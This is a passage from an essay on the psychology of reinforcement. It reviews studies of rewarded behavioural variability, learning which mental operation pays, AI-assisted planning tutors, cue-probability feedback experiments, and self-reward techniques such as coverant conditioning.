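People can learn something similar. In *Reinforcement and Induction of Operant Variability*, Neuringer (2012) describes training students to make random-like choices by giving them feedback on ten statistical tests of randomness. More than 50 earlier publications had concluded that people couldn't do this. The feedback described the whole series of choices rather than any single choice, so it was closer to process feedback than most rewards are. However, Nergaard and Holth point out that Neuringer also explained the tests and, in one experiment, suggested how students could change their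 choices to pass them. The students may have improved because they understood his explanations.

### What the food may have strengthened

The critics agree that animals vary more when they have to vary to earn food. They disagree about what the food strengthens.

One objection is about measurement. Barba (2012), in *Operant Variability*, argues that to prove that reward strengthens some property of behaviour, researchers have to reward and measure the same property. Page and Neuringer rewarded orders that differed from recent ones but measured how evenly a bird spread its pecks over all the possible orders. Their measure, the U value, is:

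U = −Σ (p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

Here p is the share of attempts on which the bird used a particular order, the sum runs over all the orders it used, and n is the number of possible orders. U is 0 if the bird always uses the same order and 1 if it uses all of them equally often. With 16 possible orders, a bird that uses four of them equally often scores 0.5.

A bird can have a high U value and still be predictable. If it went through all 16 orders in the same sequence every time, it would score a perfect 1, but anyone who knew the sequence could predict every peck. In his reply to other researchers, *Variability As a Subject Matter in a Science of Behavior*, Barba concluded that studies of this kind don't provide direct evidence that reward strengthens variability. Reward could still strengthen variability, since his objection is only to the evidence. Researchers could address the objection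 by making the food depend on the U value itself.

Marr (2012), in *Operant Variability*, has a broader worry that "variation" and "novelty", like imitation and rule-following, are categories so general that it's hard to say what belongs to them. For example, we can't call a single sequence such as LRLLRRLR varied or repetitive until we know what came before it.

Holth disputes the mechanism. He thinks several particular actions take turns gaining strength when they earn food and losing it when they don't. In one of his experiments, a rat could press any of three levers or poke its nose into a hole, and an action earned water only if the rat had done the other three since last doing it. The rat learned to cycle through all four actions and earned water nearly every time.

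In session 57, Holth hung a chain from the ceiling. The rat pulled it almost immediately and got water. It then pulled the chain several more times, although we might expect a rat that had learned to vary in general to switch to something else. When no more water came, it slowed down and returned to the other actions. Once it had done all four, pulling the chain produced water again, and the rat went through another burst of pulling. Sixteen sessions later, it was mixing all five actions fairly irregularly.

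An invented example shows how this could produce variety. Suppose an animal can do A, B or C, and always does whichever is strongest. It gets food only if the action differs from both of its last two actions. Food adds 1 to the action's strength, and no food subtracts 4.

| Step | Strength of A, B, C | Action | Food | New strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9, 7, 5 | A | Yes | A = 10 |
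| 2 | 10, 7, 5 | A | No | A = 6 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 5 | B | Yes | B = 8 |
| 4 | 6, 8, 5 | B | No | B = 4 |
| 5 | 6, 4, 5 | A | Yes | A = 7 |
| 6 | 7, 4, 5 | A | No | A = 3 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5 | C | Yes | C = 6 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 6 | C | No | C = 2 |

This animal repeats whatever worked until it stops working, then does the next strongest thing. If we continue the table, it keeps cycling through B twice, A twice and C twice. It has no habit of varying, but it uses all three actions equally often, so its U value is 1. A similar process with 256 orders to choose from and an imperfect memory might look random.

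This account also casts doubt on the replayed rewards. When the computer replayed a bird's record, the bird could use one order all day and still get food on most attempts, so that order never weakened for long. When the bird had to vary, it got no food for repeating an order. Both conditions gave the same amount of food, but only the second consistently withheld it for repetition. Nergaard and Holth therefore say that the replayed rewards control for how often food arrives but not for extinction, and they call the process "direct extinction of repetition".

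What gains or loses strength may also be smaller than a whole sequence. Machado showed in 1997 that pigeons vary their eight-peck sequences more when food depends only on how often they switch between the two keys. The variety might then be a by-product of a habit of switching, just as the extra plurals in Greenspoon's experiment seem to have come from staying with a category. Consistent with this, an animal that has just earned food tends to begin its next attempt on the key or lever it last used, while one that has missed out tends to switch.

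### Variety without memory

Nergaard and Holth also list ways rewarded variety differs from other rewarded behaviour. Animals earn more food for varying when the sequences are longer, although longer sequences are normally harder to learn. Delaying the food disrupts repetition but has little effect on variety. Alcohol also disrupts repetition much more than variety.

Neuringer thinks these facts support his view, because repeating an order takes memory, which delays and alcohol interfere with, and a random process doesn't need memory. Some of the facts are less puzzling than they look. If an order has to differ from the last five, a random generator would succeed about 72 per cent of the time with four pecks, 92 per cent with six and 98 per cent with eight, because longer orders are less likely to match by accident.

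One possible explanation for the small effect of delay is that the bird uses the same random process on every attempt. Late food would still follow that process, even if other pecks had come in between, so credit assignment would be easy. A particular order of pecks, by contrast, may be several attempts old by the time the food arrives. If this guess is right, a late reward might do more for a habit of thought that someone always uses than for one particular thought.

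The finding that animals vary less as they get closer to a possible reward also supports the critics. In one experiment, animals had to produce four acceptable sequences to earn food, and the first two were more varied than the last two. Ordinary rewarded behaviour becomes more accurate as the reward approaches, but these animals became less likely to do what the task required. Food seems to encourage repetition even when the task rewards variety.

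Sessions in which pigeons earned food on every attempt are also awkward for the critics to explain, because no order went unrewarded. Nergaard and Holth reply that missed rewards may have shaped the birds' behaviour earlier, and that birds can learn a fixed cycle when the requirement is easy. In one study, pigeons developed such cycles when an order had to differ from the last one or the last five, but not when it had to differ from the last ten.

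### What would settle the matter

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because any rule that rewards variety also withholds reward from repetition. They make the same predictions about actions the animal has already tried, whether or not those actions were rewarded, but different predictions about actions it has never tried.

For example, researchers could train pigeons to vary their pecks when a red light is on. They could then keep the light on, replace the keys with several new actions, such as pulling a string or stepping on a pedal, and reward each action every time.

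| What the training strengthened or weakened | What the birds should do with the new actions |
| --- | --- |
| A general habit of varying | Vary them from the start |
| Each of the old actions separately | Repeat the first one that pays |

A comparison group could learn to follow lights showing which key would be rewarded next. These birds would also use the keys in many different orders, but without having to come up with them. If the first group alone then varied the new actions, that would be strong evidence that reward had strengthened a way of generating behaviour. Nergaard and Holth recommend distinct actions like these, because it's clear where one ends and the next begins, and they want experiments without forced pauses. To satisfy Barba, the researchers should also reward the same measure of variety that they report.

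Holth's experiment came close to this test, and the rat failed it, since it repeated the new action that was rewarded. But this was one rat with one new action, and it had learned a fixed sequence of four actions, which isn't the kind of random behaviour Neuringer has in mind. The porpoise experiment also came close, and the porpoises seemed to pass. They produced movements that had never been rewarded before, although the loss of reward at the start of each session could have pushed them to do so. On present evidence, the critics' explanation assumes less and covers most of the results, but the porpoises remain the best reason not to accept it completely.

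### Learning a hard sequence

A teacher may not mind which explanation is right as long as rewarding variety helps people learn. It helped rats in a 2000 experiment by Neuringer and two colleagues, who tried to teach them difficult sequences of lever presses, such as RLLRL. Some rats earned food only for the target sequence, and they gave up pressing. Other rats also earned food about once a minute for any other sequence. They kept pressing but didn't learn the longer targets. A third group earned the extra food only for sequences they had seldom used, and only this group learned the longer targets.

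Maes and van der Goot tried a similar method with undergraduates in 2006, using the keys 1 and 2 and the target 211212. Students who heard only about the target did best. Doolan and Bizo (2013), in *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*, suspected that differences in method might explain the contrast with the rats, so they followed the rat experiment more closely. They divided 39 students into three groups of 13. Each student entered up to 360 sequences and earned points for correct ones.

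As in 2006, students who earned points only for the target entered it more often by the end than students who also earned points for variety. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but it has now appeared in two studies. Students who could earn extra points for any sequence fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group.

The students probably didn't need help with variety. There are only 64 sequences of six digits made from 1 and 2, so anyone who avoided repeats would find the target within 64 attempts. Even someone pressing at random would have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding it within 360 attempts. The rats rewarded only for the target sequence stopped because they rarely got food, but the students kept going because the experimenters had asked them to figure out the correct sequence.

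The extra points were also misleading for these students. If only 211212 earns points, the first point reveals the answer. But a student in the variety group might enter 112122, get a point meant to encourage exploration, reasonably conclude that the sequence was correct, and waste several attempts on it. Rewarding variety may still help people who are stuck in a routine or about to give up, as the rats were, but neither study tested people like that.

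## Learning which mental operation pays

When a student enters 112122, the experimenter sees which keys were pressed but has to guess at the thinking behind them. To test whether a reward can strengthen a way of thinking, researchers need a task where each way of thinking produces a different visible answer and where repeating an old answer is useless. Hitchcock and Frank (2024), in *The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior*, built such a task from simple sums.

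### Adding, subtracting and typing letters

In one half of the experiment, an abstract picture appeared on the screen with two numbers, such as 18 and 3. People could add them and type 21, or subtract and type 15. For each picture, one of the two operations brought more reward, and people had to learn which by trial and error. The numbers changed every time, so someone who had won by typing 21 couldn't rely on 21 again. They had to remember that adding had worked for that picture.

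In the other half, each picture came with one pair of letters at the top of the screen and another at the bottom, and people typed one of the two pairs. The letters also changed every time. The odds of winning and the amount of typing were the same as for the sums.

Each half used four pictures. For one, the better choice won money 90 per cent of the time and the worse choice 10 per cent. For another, the figures were 40 and 10 per cent, which made the better choice harder to spot. The other two pictures used losses instead of wins, with the same two levels of difficulty.

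People made 160 choices with feedback in each half, then 32 more without it. The test without feedback mattered because difficulty during learning sometimes improves later memory, so the sums might have slowed people down at first but helped them afterwards. Hitchcock and Frank expected the sums to hurt later performance instead, because doing a sum might interfere with crediting the reward to the choice between adding and subtracting.

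A second experiment tested whether arithmetic itself was the obstacle. The mental operations were now putting letters into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and the comparison task was typing numbers from one diagonal of the screen or the other.

Hitchcock and Frank recruited 300 adults online, 150 for each experiment. They excluded people who did no better than chance on the easier pictures or who made the same choice at least 50 times in a row. This left 125 people in the first experiment and 138 in the second. In the table, a negative coefficient means people made the better choice less often with mental operations than with plain key presses.

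| | Coefficient | Better with mental operations | Better with key presses | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums, learning | −0.18 | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Sums, later test | −0.46 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| Alphabetical order, learning | −0.17 | 39% | about 60% | under 1% |
| Alphabetical order, later test | −0.35 | 36% | 46% | 19% |

All four coefficients were statistically significant. They are in log odds, which are hard to picture. If we read each one as the whole gap between the two halves, someone who was right 75 per cent of the time with letters would be right with sums about 71 per cent of the time during learning and about 65 per cent in the later test. The extra difficulty clearly didn't help people remember.

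The gap is modest, and at least a third of people did better with mental operations. Some of them may be especially good at this kind of learning, but many of the others may just have been lucky. Someone whose true accuracy was 75 per cent in both halves would typically get two scores about 11 percentage points apart, because each score is based on only 32 choices. Hitchcock and Frank acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the variation between people is meaningful.

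People did learn which operation to use, though. Because the numbers kept changing, the money must have strengthened something more general than a particular answer, and in this small sense it strengthened a process for generating answers.

However, the conditions were very favourable to learning. People had only two operations to choose between, had practised both, knew that one was rewarded more, and saw the result at once. They could also put what they had learned into words, such as "add for the spiral". Like the students who guessed what the murmurs meant, they may have learned as much by reasoning as by automatic reinforcement.

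### Forgotten values or misplaced credit

To explain the gap, Hitchcock and Frank compared several models of how people might learn in this task. The best one gives each choice a value, updates the value of the chosen option by its prediction error, and lets every other value fade a little on each trial:

new value = (1 − d) × old value + d × starting value

Here d is the rate of fading. In the first experiment, its median was 0.16 for sums and 0.13 for letters. At those rates, people would keep 50 and 57 per cent of what they had learned about an operation after four trials with other pictures. In the second experiment, the medians were 0.20 and 0.16, so people would keep 41 and 50 per cent.

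People whose values for mental operations faded faster also tended to choose worse among those operations, both during learning and in the later test. Hitchcock and Frank interpret this as a sign of poorer credit assignment, because holding two numbers in mind and working on them uses the same short-term memory needed to link a reward to a choice.

This interpretation is plausible but goes further than the data. The difference in fading was statistically significant only in the second experiment, and it is hard to measure. When Hitchcock and Frank simulated people with known rates and estimated those rates from the simulated choices, they got the direction of the difference right only 71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

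Fading also sounds more like forgetting than like crediting the wrong thing. If people forgot faster in the mental half, a long wait before a picture came back should have hurt their performance more there. Waiting hurt performance in both halves, but it did more harm in the mental half only in the second experiment, and only in one of two analyses. Hitchcock and Frank think people formed weaker values for mental operations in the first place.

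They also mention two simpler explanations. Adding takes time, so the reward comes longer after the person decides to add, and such a delay would have made learning harder for Thorndike's cats too. Adding also has no location or appearance on the screen, which may make it harder to identify as what led to the reward.

The study has other limits. Hitchcock and Frank didn't preregister it, so they didn't publicly commit to their predictions and analyses in advance. All the participants came from an online panel in the United States. The operations had no emotional content, and how quickly values faded wasn't clearly linked to how much people said they worried or brooded. Hitchcock and Frank also don't expect the result to apply to mental acts that don't involve holding or changing material, such as turning attention elsewhere. The taxpayer who switches to thinking about lunch may therefore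 learn that habit quite easily.

### Learning how to think from results

The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder uses the term "metacognitive reinforcement learning" for the idea that people learn from rewards and punishments which way of thinking to use. In his essay *Learning to make better decisions*, he points out that the dopamine signal that trains simple habits also reaches the prefrontal cortex, which runs our most elaborate strategies. He concludes that the same kind of learning may shape both the habits and the strategies. For example, the joy of solving a hard maths problem would reinforce the thinking that led to the solution, and half an hour of frustration would make the failed approaches less likely next time.

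The example assumes that the joy reinforces the right mental operation, which is in doubt. Lieder acknowledges this problem, noting that someone can apply the same strategy to two nearly identical decisions about shares and make money on one but lose it on the other. They can also make the right decision for the wrong reasons. Most of the time, he says, thinking feels neither good nor bad, because we get no feedback on how well we are doing it.

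Effort adds a further bias, because hard thinking is tiring straight away while its benefits tend to arrive late. Lieder suggests that this is partly why many people learn to get by with as little thought as possible. In the earlier example, careful thinking earned 0.2 more reward per question than guessing. If the effort feels like a loss of 0.1 per question, the push towards careful thinking falls from 0.042 to 0.021. If it feels like a loss of 0.2, the push disappears, and with any larger loss the learner drifts towards guessing.

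Guessing is sensible when the effort of thinking really outweighs the benefit of the extra right answers. It becomes a mistake when the learner feels the effort fully but the reward only faintly, because the reward comes months later.

Lieder reports several findings in favour of his idea. With Paul Krueger and Tom Griffiths, he found that a reinforcement learning model could explain how an environment's rewards affect the speed at which people learn to plan further ahead. Similar models matched how people learn when to use which strategy, when to override an impulse, and how much effort to put into overriding it. In these studies, people's strategies changed roughly as they would if reward were training them. But they would change in much the same way if people worked out that the large rewards lay far ahead and planned accordingly.

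### A penalty for each poor step

The world gives us unreliable feedback on our thinking, so Lieder and his colleagues tried to supply better feedback. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer tutor they built, which commented on each step of a plan as people made it.

In their game, a player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge and collects the money at each stop. The amounts are hidden at first, but the player can pay $1 to click on a location and see what it holds. The clicks reveal how the player is planning, much as typing 21 reveals that someone has added.

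The possible amounts grow with distance:

| Location | Possible amounts, all equally likely | Average gain from one look, after the fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | −4, −2, +2, +4 | $0.50 |
| Second step | −8, −4, +4, +8 | $2 |
| Third step | −48, −24, +24, +48 | $17 |

The last column assumes that the player is choosing between two routes, can look at only one location, and takes the route it is on if the amount there is positive and the other route if it is negative. An end point holds +24 or +48 half the time, so looking at one is worth (24 + 48)/4 = $18 on average, minus the $1 fee. A sensible player therefore starts at the far end. In the full game, the best strategy, as calculated by computer, is to check the end points first and head straight for any that holds +48 without looking at the steps on the way.

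The computer also calculated how much each possible click was worth at every stage. Whenever a player took a worse step than the best one available, the tutor made them wait, with a longer wait for a costlier mistake, and highlighted the locations they should have clicked. Moving off without any planning cost 42 seconds. (The paper calls the delay "negative reinforcement", but it is punishment.)

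One group practised with this tutor for ten rounds. A second group got the same sort of delay, along with advice about their first move, such as "You should have moved left", but not about their clicks. A third group practised with no comments. Everyone then played without feedback. In the scores below, 0 is what a player would earn by choosing routes at random and 100 is what the best known strategy would earn.

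| Test | Tutored on each planning step | Told about the first move | Practice only | Tutor's advantage over practice only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Planning a five-step flight | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| The flight task, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| A game with equal stakes at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 0.61 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

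The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect and 0.2 a small one. The first three tests and the road trip followed training on the spider game. People who played the game with equal stakes had practised that game with a separate tutor.

Comments on the first move didn't reliably help in any of these tests, perhaps partly because they relied on hindsight. Suppose a player finds +48 at one end point and goes straight there, which is the best strategy. Another end point that the player never looked at also holds +48, and the route to it is worth more. The program then punishes the player's good planning with a delay and a message that they should have gone the other way, even though they had no good reason to pay to find that out.

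The tutor's advantage over plain practice is therefore the fairer measure. The players who only practised still learned something, and by the test they began at the far end in 66 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent for the tutored players. Callaway and colleagues found that this habit accounted for the tutor's entire effect on scores in the first test.

### One habit or better planning

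Players who have learned to look at the end first may have become better planners, or they may have picked up a useful rule. The equal-stakes game had no such simple rule, and its best strategy involved following up promising routes and knowing when to stop looking. Tutored players improved, but only 17 per cent of their play resembled this strategy, compared with 0.6 per cent after practice alone.

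The road trip was a better test of whether the training carried over. Players had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport, typing city names into a search engine to see hotel prices. Hotel prices varied much more in airport cities than elsewhere, so it again helped to check the possible destinations first. Before this task, the researchers told those who had played the game that the game was a metaphor for life, and asked them to think about where else its lesson might apply.

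Even with this broad hint, most of the benefit disappeared. Nearly all the tutored players had learned to start at the end in the spider game, but in the road trip they checked an airport city first only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for both the group that only practised and the group told about its first moves. The tutored players scored slightly higher than the practice group in a preregistered one-sided test, but not reliably higher than the group told about its first moves. Callaway and colleagues think the effect would probably be smaller still in everyday life, because participants could easily guess that two tasks in the same online session were related.

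In a further experiment, tutored players kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. This suggests that they had learned a procedure without gaining much insight into when it works. Schwartz's students kept repeating sequences of key presses that had been rewarded, and the tutored players seem to have done something similar with a way of searching.

The researchers also separated the tutor's penalties from its advice. They compared 417 people in four groups of about equal size:

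| | No advice | Advice on the best step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 75.8 | 71.8 |
| Penalty | 77.7 | 87.5 |

Only the combination of delay and advice clearly beat plain practice. Callaway and colleagues consider the delay penalty especially important, but alone it raised scores by just 2 points. Players can tell from a delay that they have gone wrong, but not what to do instead, and they may have ignored advice when there was no penalty for doing so. The result fits Skinner's doubts about punishment, and it makes the tutor poor evidence that feelings alone can train good thinking.

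In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Lieder and two colleagues showed people the computer's rule as a flowchart. The flowchart improved their planning in three kinds of problem, and in one experiment it worked better than training with feedback on performance. This suggests that people can adopt a better strategy from a clear explanation, without having each step reinforced. Advice alone may have failed in the tutor's game because it highlighted separate clicks and left players to work out the rule.

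These problems were all simplified, in that a click always revealed the truth about a location. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes a later tutor for settings where players can see only part of the situation. These settings are closer to daily life, where even a careful look gives only partial information. The tutor gives players feedback on how they plan as the problems get harder.

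### When results make judgement worse

Long before anyone built a planning tutor, psychologists were running experiments in which people predict something from cues that are right only some of the time. Holzworth's (1999) *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* summarises decades of this work.

In a 1965 experiment, Todd and Hammond showed 72 students cards with a circle on them. The students had to estimate a number on the back of each card from three cues: the size of the circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group saw the correct number after every card. A second group was told how strongly each cue was related to the number and how strongly they had been relying on it. The second group did better than the first. A third group got both kinds of information and did no better than the second.

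In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave each of 30 undergraduates the result after every trial, information about how the task worked, or both. They reported that seeing the results wasn't needed for improvement and made performance worse.

True information can harm someone who already knows the rule. Suppose a set of cases has an average value of 50, and individual results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who estimates 50 every time does as well as anyone can. But if they adjust their estimate after each result, with a learning rate of 0.3, a result of 65 moves their next estimate from 50 to 54.5, although nothing about the cases has changed. In the long run, their estimates will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 4.2 (10 × √(0.3/1.7)), only because they are responding to random variation.

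A learning rate of 0.1 would reduce the wandering to about 2.3, but someone who started with a wrong estimate would then need about seven results, instead of two, to get halfway to the right one. People who know little therefore benefit most from results, which are most disruptive to those who already know what to do.

In a 1977 study of 160 students by Schmitt, Coyle and Saari, students applied their own judgement less consistently when they saw results, but came slightly closer to giving each cue its proper weight. In another experiment from that year, people received complete instructions before they started, and those who then saw uncertain results did worse than those who saw none. People who switched from seeing no results to seeing them performed worse but thought they were becoming more accurate, while those who switched the other way improved but felt less sure of themselves. People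 who choose their training by how much they seem to be learning may well choose the kind that makes them perform worse.

In his 1980 paper "In one word: Not from experience", the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that nobody had shown that experience improves judgement. People look for cases that confirm what they think, assume there must be a definite cause, and pay too little attention to evidence against their ideas. Verplanck's students, who became certain of a rule that didn't exist, behaved in much this way.

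Brehmer's title goes too far, at least for simple tasks. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people only results as feedback over 200 trials. By the end, the participants' estimates correlated 0.73 with the true values, against a best possible 0.83, and they ranked the three cues in the right order of importance. In 1981 Leonard Adelman found that results were as useful as information about the task when the cue labels correctly suggested how the task worked, but less useful when the labels gave no hint.

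The harm that Hammond, Summers and Deane found is therefore most likely when chance plays a large part in the results and people already have a better guide than the latest result.

### Feedback about the task or about oneself

These experiments mostly tested the effect of giving people information about the task, such as "circle size matters twice as much as the pointer". That is different from commenting on how someone reasoned, as an accountant might with a taxpayer, so the experiments don't prove that process feedback beats outcome feedback, though they are sometimes taken to.

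In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues separate three kinds of information that psychologists often present together: how the cues relate to the answer, how the person has been using the cues, and how well the person's judgements fit the task. A later article from the same group, *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, reports that the first kind was the one people needed, and describes a further experiment with 323 students to check this.

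A small 1973 study by Nystedt and Magnusson supports the same conclusion. Twelve students predicted other students' achievement from five test scores. They did much better when they knew how well each test predicted achievement. Telling them how much weight they had been giving to each test added nothing.

Telling people how they have been thinking is apparently not enough to improve their thinking. A judge who hears that he has relied heavily on the pointer still doesn't know whether that was wise. The spider tutor, by contrast, compared each click with the best click, so its comments covered both what the player had done and what the task required.

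Even information about the task doesn't always help. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* describes an experiment in which 972 people each made 300 predictions from cues that were either present or absent. None of the kinds of feedback tested improved performance, and all of them made it worse except telling people what percentage they had got right.

Most studies with numerical cues had found at least some kinds of extra feedback useful. In *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) concluded that feedback can also help with present-or-absent cues, as long as it helps people work out whether each cue makes an outcome more or less likely. For instance, telling a doctor that rashes matter is useful only if the doctor knows whether a rash makes an illness more or less likely.

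### When nobody knows the right steps

Feedback on someone's steps requires a standard to judge them by. In the card experiments, the researchers had decided how much each cue would count, so they could tell the students. The spider tutor needed access to the player's planning steps, a complete description of the game, and a computer that could calculate the best step at every point. Even the five-step flight task was too large to solve exactly, so the researchers measured players against an approximation.

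Outside the laboratory, all three requirements are hard to meet. Even in the spider game, players may have planned in their heads without clicking, and the tutor couldn't comment on that. Nobody can fully describe in advance how a company will fare or what a scientific problem will involve. An accountant can check whether a taxpayer looked up the right rule because the rule already exists, but nobody could have told the first doctors to see a new disease which symptoms to weigh most heavily.

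People can sometimes fill this gap by collecting many results before learning from them. In the earlier example, the cases average 50 and scatter by 10. Someone who adjusts after every result wanders by 4.2, but the average of 100 results is typically off by only 10/√100 = 1. Similarly, doctors who pool the records of many patients can estimate how much each symptom matters and teach those weights to the next doctor.

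Pooling needs many similar cases, however, and some decisions have few or none. A person chooses a career only a few times, and a mathematician may spend ten years on one problem. Feedback on the steps can still catch definite errors. A colleague who doesn't know how to prove a theorem can point out that line twelve doesn't follow from line eleven, but can't say whether the approach is promising.

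This partial feedback has its own risk, because it covers only the steps that someone knows how to check. If the mathematician's colleagues praise her for every line without a mistake, she has good reason to stay with short, safe arguments and leave the difficult idea alone, even if it would have led to the proof.

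## Techniques for rewarding one's own thinking

The mathematician knows about a promising idea before her colleagues do, so she could also give herself a small reward at once instead of waiting for the proof. But she would be judging her own idea, and nobody else would check whether she had earned the reward. Psychologists tried self-reward with smokers and dieters in the 1960s and 1970s, and members of the rationality community have since developed their own methods.

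### Homme's coverants

In 1965 the American psychologist Lloyd Homme proposed that people could make useful thoughts more frequent by reinforcing them. He called private thoughts, images and feelings "coverants", short for "covert operants", because he assumed they obey the same laws as outward behaviour. For rewards he relied on the psychologist David Premack's rule that a frequent behaviour can reinforce a rare one if the person has to do the rare one first.

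Suppose a smoker drinks coffee several times a day. Before each cup, he thinks about lung cancer and then about how much healthier he would feel if he stopped smoking. The coffee should make both thoughts more frequent, and the thoughts should put him off cigarettes.

Homme's early successes mostly involved outward behaviour. School dropouts worked through reading and maths courses to earn coffee or cigarette breaks, and three-year-olds learned letters to earn privileges such as pushing the experimenter around on a wheeled chair. These cases support Premack's rule but don't show whether it applies to thoughts.

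Hark (1970), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Coverant Conditioning*, randomly assigned 51 smokers to three groups. All of them kept a diary of their smoking. Two groups also had an extra meeting with an experimenter, and one of these learned Homme's method. The group that learned it smoked least after both four and eight weeks, but the only significant difference was between this group and the diary-only group at four weeks. It never did significantly better than the group that had the extra meeting without the method, which is the most important comparison. Hark thought that working with someone who had official status was a powerful treatment in itself, but he still recommended adding Homme's method.

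Tyler and Straughan (1970), in *Coverant Control and Breath Holding as Techniques for the Treatment of Obesity*, compared coverant control with breath holding and relaxation in 57 women who wanted to lose weight. In coverant control, a woman would imagine how ugly her fat was and then how attractive she would look when slim, before doing something routine such as turning on the kitchen tap. Over nine weeks, the women who did this lost an average of 0.75 pounds. Those who held their breath when tempted by fattening food lost 0.43 pounds, and those who learned to relax gained 0.53. None of these differences was statistically significant.

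Weight and cigarette counts are only indirect measures, though, because the method could have made the thoughts more frequent without making anyone eat or smoke less. Horan, in *Negative coverant probability*, suggested that smokers may already think about the dangers constantly and smoke anyway, in which case a few extra thoughts of cancer would hardly matter. If they instead avoid such thoughts, Homme was right that the thoughts are rare, but smokers may also be unwilling to practise them. A person alone in the kitchen can always turn on the tap without first picturing the ugly image.

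Smith and Delprato (1976), in *Stimulus Control of Covert Behaviors (Urges)*, studied private events more directly by having four smokers record their urges as well as their cigarettes. When two of them tried not to smoke on alternate days, the number of urges didn't rise and fall with the number of cigarettes, so the urges weren't just a by-product of smoking. Urges were also more common in a situation the person associated with smoking. Smith and Delprato point out that we would expect this if smoking reinforces the urge that comes before it. But the urges could also come from classical conditioning, as when a dinner bell makes people think of food.

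### The candy bar

Scott Alexander considers a more recent version in *Can You Condition Yourself?*. People he knew had taken up "training your inner pigeon", in which someone might eat a candy bar each time they did their homework. Alexander doubted that the candy would gradually make homework enjoyable, or that it would give someone a reason to put up with it.

He argues against the first possibility using his own dinners as evidence. For decades he has sat down with a plate and silverware just before eating something he likes. Yet when he tried going through the motions without food, he didn't enjoy it and felt no urge to do it again. He thinks this is because he plans his own dinners, so the food doesn't surprise him, and he should learn nothing from a reward he fully expects.

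However, an expected reward can still keep a habit going, and Alexander says that he rarely skips dinner. A reader called Divia added that people learn to set the table only when food is coming, much as pigeons learn to vary their pecks only when the keys are a certain colour. So the dinner example doesn't show that the food failed to reinforce anything. It does suggest that homework without candy would soon feel like silverware without dinner. (Two other readers said they did have pointless food habits, such as checking a fridge that they knew held nothing they wanted.)

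Expecting the candy may also move the surprise to an earlier moment. Suppose a student expects her evening to be worth 0, then decides to do her homework and have the candy, which together are worth 0.3 to her after subtracting the effort. By the temporal difference rule that Mijic used to explain ugh fields, the prediction error of 0.3 occurs when she decides, and there is none when she eats the candy. If planning can raise her expectations in this way, the candy would strengthen the decision to start, as she wants. Once she expects to make that decision every evening, the learning stops, though the habit may remain.

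Alexander's argument against the second possibility is that candy can't motivate someone to do homework more strongly than they want the candy. If a box is sitting uneaten in the fridge, they evidently don't want it much. One reader replied that a reward can be worth more to someone who has earned it. Another, Carl Shulman, described a locked chocolate box at home, with one person keeping the box and another the key, and said it worked pretty well.

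The lock matters because of what the student could do instead. Suppose the candy is worth 3 to her and the homework costs her 2:

| | Homework, then candy | Candy without homework | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else has the key | +1 | Not available | 0 |
| She has the key | +1 | +3 | 0 |

If she has the key, she does better by cheating, unless breaking her own rule bothers her by more than 2.

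### Who decides whether the reward is earned

Alexander found a study in which candy helped people study only if others held them accountable. His description closely matches *Self-reinforcement effects* (Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues, 1985). In that study, rewarding themselves for studying didn't help people when nobody else knew their goals or the terms of the reward. The procedure did help when others knew, but having people give themselves the reward added nothing.

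*The effect of feedback and self reinforcement instructions on studying performance* (Hayes, Munt and colleagues, 1986) tested whether the rewards were too weak. Self-reward again worked only when students got feedback from someone else, and it worked whether or not they set terms for the reward. Setting a goal seemed to be the important part. In a second experiment, the same sort of rewards did reinforce studying in similar students, so weak rewards can't easily explain the result.

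Goldiamond (1976) argued in *Self-reinforcement* that the term hides the real issue, which is who decides whether the person has met the requirement. In a laboratory, a machine detects when a pigeon has raised its head far enough, but a student rewarding herself must judge whether a half-hearted hour counts as studying. The problem is worse when she rewards her thoughts, because other people can't see them.

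Other results are more favourable. In one experiment, people who rewarded themselves with sections of a television film for solving problems solved more than people who got rest periods instead, and about as many as people whom the experimenter rewarded with the film. But two other measures showed no benefit, and Alexander would object that using an experimenter's reward in a laboratory isn't the same as using your own. Reviewers of research in schools concluded in 1995 that self-control methods improve students' work and social behaviour. These methods also include recording and evaluating one's own behaviour, so the review doesn't show how much the reward contributed. In another study, students who recorded their study time and also rewarded or punished themselves with ratings did no better than students who only recorded it.

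### Rewards and lost interest

Alexander also worried that candy would make people like homework less. This is the overjustification effect, in which an expected reward reduces a person's interest in an activity. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett demonstrated it in a classic 1973 study of 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew to get a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, when all the children could choose what to play with, those who had drawn for the certificate spent only about half as much time drawing as the others.

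The children who got the surprise certificate lost no interest, so receiving a reward wasn't enough to cause harm. The usual explanation is that children who expected a certificate came to think of drawing as something they did to get one.

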